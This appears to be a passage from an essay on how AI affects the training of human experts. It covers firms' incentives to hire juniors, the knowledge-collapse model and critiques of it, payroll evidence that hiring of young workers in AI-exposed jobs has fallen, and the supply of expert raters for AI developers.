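A firm that expects to need experts in ten years could keep hiring beginners even if AI does the routine work more cheaply, but many employers can use the skills it teaches them. Once the firm has paid to train someone, a rival that paid nothing can offer a higher salary. The firm then recovers little of what it spent, whether it matches the offer or loses the employee. Firms have more reason to teach skills that are useful only to them.

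Beginners have traditionally paid for part of their own training by doing useful work for low wages. Suppose a junior costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $50,000. The firm is investing $10,000 a year in a future expert. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and the investment rises to $55,000. Few juniors could accept a pay cut large enough to make up the difference. (These numbers are also invented.)

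AI developers face the same problem with raters. A developer that spent months teaching contractors to judge proofs or medical advice could soon lose them to a competitor. Developers could share the cost of training, or require contractors to stay for a time afterwards, but each would still prefer that the others paid.

### When private effort feeds public knowledge

Individuals can also invest too little in learning, because other people receive part of the benefit. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer mainly wants to get one system working again. A clear public account of the bug would help many other developers but bring the engineer little reward.

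In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. A person's effort produces both kinds, but people consider only their own case when deciding how hard to work. AI gives advice about the case, so as the advice improves, people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

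General knowledge X, measured by how precisely people know the current state of the world, develops like this:

1 ÷ (next period's X) = 1 ÷ (X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort creates, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Knowledge goes out of date, so maintaining it takes continued effort.

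The long-run outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Halving the reward halves effort if the elasticity is 1, but cuts it to a sixteenth if the elasticity is 4.

- **Elasticity below 4.** General knowledge settles at a positive level, which falls as AI gets more accurate. It approaches zero only as the AI's advice becomes perfect.
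- **Elasticity above 4.** A trap appears. If general knowledge starts too low, it shrinks to nothing. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, it shrinks to nothing wherever it starts.

The threshold of 4 comes from the model's behavior when little knowledge is left. Maintaining that knowledge then takes effort proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is greater than 2, so chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks. The threshold is specific to the model's formulas, and it can be higher or lower than 4 in an extension that changes how closely public knowledge depends on private effort.

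In this model, making AI more accurate helps people up to a point, then leaves them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately limiting the accuracy of AI advice. Better sharing of what people learn helps at every level of AI accuracy.

The model has no raters or labels, and each generation makes one decision and is replaced, so nobody lives long enough to lose a skill. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations do not overlap and everyone has the same preferences, and argues that changing these assumptions would alter the results on stability. If generations overlapped, for example, older people who learned before AI could go on teaching younger ones. But the model points to a risk that the simple stock of skill leaves out. If general knowledge declines across a whole field, everyone a developer could hire from that field is affected, so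 more careful recruitment would not help.

### How seriously to take the collapse

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026), Kallel and El Louadi appraise the model and the exaggerated claims about it on social media. They accept that people add too little to shared knowledge when the whole burden of doing so falls on them, and that AI could make this worse. Their main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies a great deal. Doctors and lawyers may keep learning when AI gives good answers, because they have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, while people whose effort nobody monitors may not. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training.

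Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as it has with protein structures. The original paper partly addresses this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although it still declines as AI advice improves. But in mathematics, where AI now proves new theorems that a computer can check, AI's contribution is growing quickly and could outweigh the lost human effort there. The contribution is likely to be smaller in fields where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right.

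Their other objections are that the model can't represent new kinds of skill that AI may create, that people raised similar alarms about writing and printing, and that no company would willingly make its product less accurate. The history is only mildly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, writing and printing did not draw conclusions for people.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be reasoning less, or they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. Either would reduce public knowledge, but only the first would mean they were practising less.

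To measure how effort responds, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times and tracking their public contributions, including how many people stop contributing. They warn that this would measure only the short-run response, while collapse depends on the long-run one. They also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction, but it comes from their simplified version. In the original equations, the AI's accuracy is fixed, and its advice loses value because people no longer know enough to use it.

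Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, come closer to the full argument about feedback by describing a loop in which human ability improves data, better data improves models, and heavier use of models reduces human ability. They call their account conceptual and did not fit it to data. They report a tipping point beyond which the system degenerates, but their equations do not produce one. For any fixed level of reliance on AI, the equations are linear and have a single stable outcome, which gradually gets worse as reliance rises.

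### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*The Missing Junior Loop* predicts that firms will employ fewer beginners in work that AI can do, a prediction that can be tested with payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups.

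Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

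A newsletter by Yesha Sivan says the Stanford team found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. The team has since improved how it matches jobs to occupations, so an updated figure could differ. Developers don't account for the whole pattern, which remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations and technology firms.

Some rival explanations fit the data poorly. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, argues that higher interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains after adjusting for remote work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers.

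Other findings fit less well with AI as the main cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

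Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be much smaller than the 70% cut in practice in the example. If the number of people entering a profession stayed 19% lower permanently and a tenth of its experts left each year, the profession would be about 8% smaller after five years and 19% smaller in the long run. Developers would notice little at first, since today's 22-year-olds would not have become senior experts for another decade or so. The loss could be greater if hiring keeps falling or if the juniors who do get jobs leave most of the work to AI, which would not appear in payroll records.

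Experience may also be becoming more valuable. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. In a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, novices pick up tacit knowledge by working with experts, so a firm that automates entry-level tasks gains today but slows the passing of that knowledge to the next generation.

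### Would higher pay solve the shortage?

If expert judges became scarce, developers would have to pay them more. Higher pay would quickly attract experts from other jobs, with some harm to the hospitals and firms they left. It would attract newcomers much more slowly, since a beginner with full practice in the table takes ten years to reach a skill of 0.65. Students would also have to believe that the high pay would last, and the Codifier's Curse gives them a reason to doubt it.

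The reports of labellers' pay described earlier can't show whether this has begun, because they cover only a few projects at single points in time. In one project, reviewing questions paid half as much as writing them. One would expect the opposite if checking were already the scarce skill, but a single project is weak evidence. A better test would track both pay and the hours developers buy. Rising pay would more likely come from growing demand if hours also rose, and from shrinking supply if hours fell.

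Higher pay also can't guarantee better judgement when employers have trouble measuring it. High pay would have attracted the Finnish accountants, who had lost the skill, as readily as people who still had it, so developers would also need to test how well applicants perform without AI.

Practice with AI is a second way to maintain supply. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, simulated practice can replace routine work. With a decay rate of 0.1 and routine work that adds only 0.03 a year, keeping skill at 0.8 would require simulation to add another 0.05 a year, or half of a full year's practice. Somebody has to pay for that time, whereas juniors used to learn through paid work. Practice with a machine can work, as it has for chess players and for students whose AI tutors give hints, at least when people still have to find the answer themselves.

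Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because AI can also learn to do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. The limit may matter less for judges than it seems. A trainee radiologist can practise on old scans with known outcomes, without a perfect simulation of future patients. However, the trainee would learn little from those scans about new diseases or machines, where a human check may be most useful.

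The supply of experts also matters less if developers no longer need their labels, as is already the case for answers that a program can check. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, argues in a VentureBeat opinion piece that doing without these labels will be harder in law, medicine and other fields where the rules change and results can take years to appear. Developers can have an AI grade answers against a written list of criteria, but the list contains only what its author knew to look for. Al-Dahle also says big technology companies have halved their hiring of new graduates since 2019. He gives no source, and part of that period came before ChatGPT.

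His more original point is that the supply of expert judges depends on other employers' demand for their skills. People rarely train for years to label data. They become doctors, lawyers or mathematicians because employers want those skills, and developers then hire some of them for a few hours a week. If AI took over most of the ordinary work in a profession, people would have less reason to enter it, and developers would have to pay for whole careers to keep a supply of judges. That would cost far more than buying spare hours from people whom another employer has trained.
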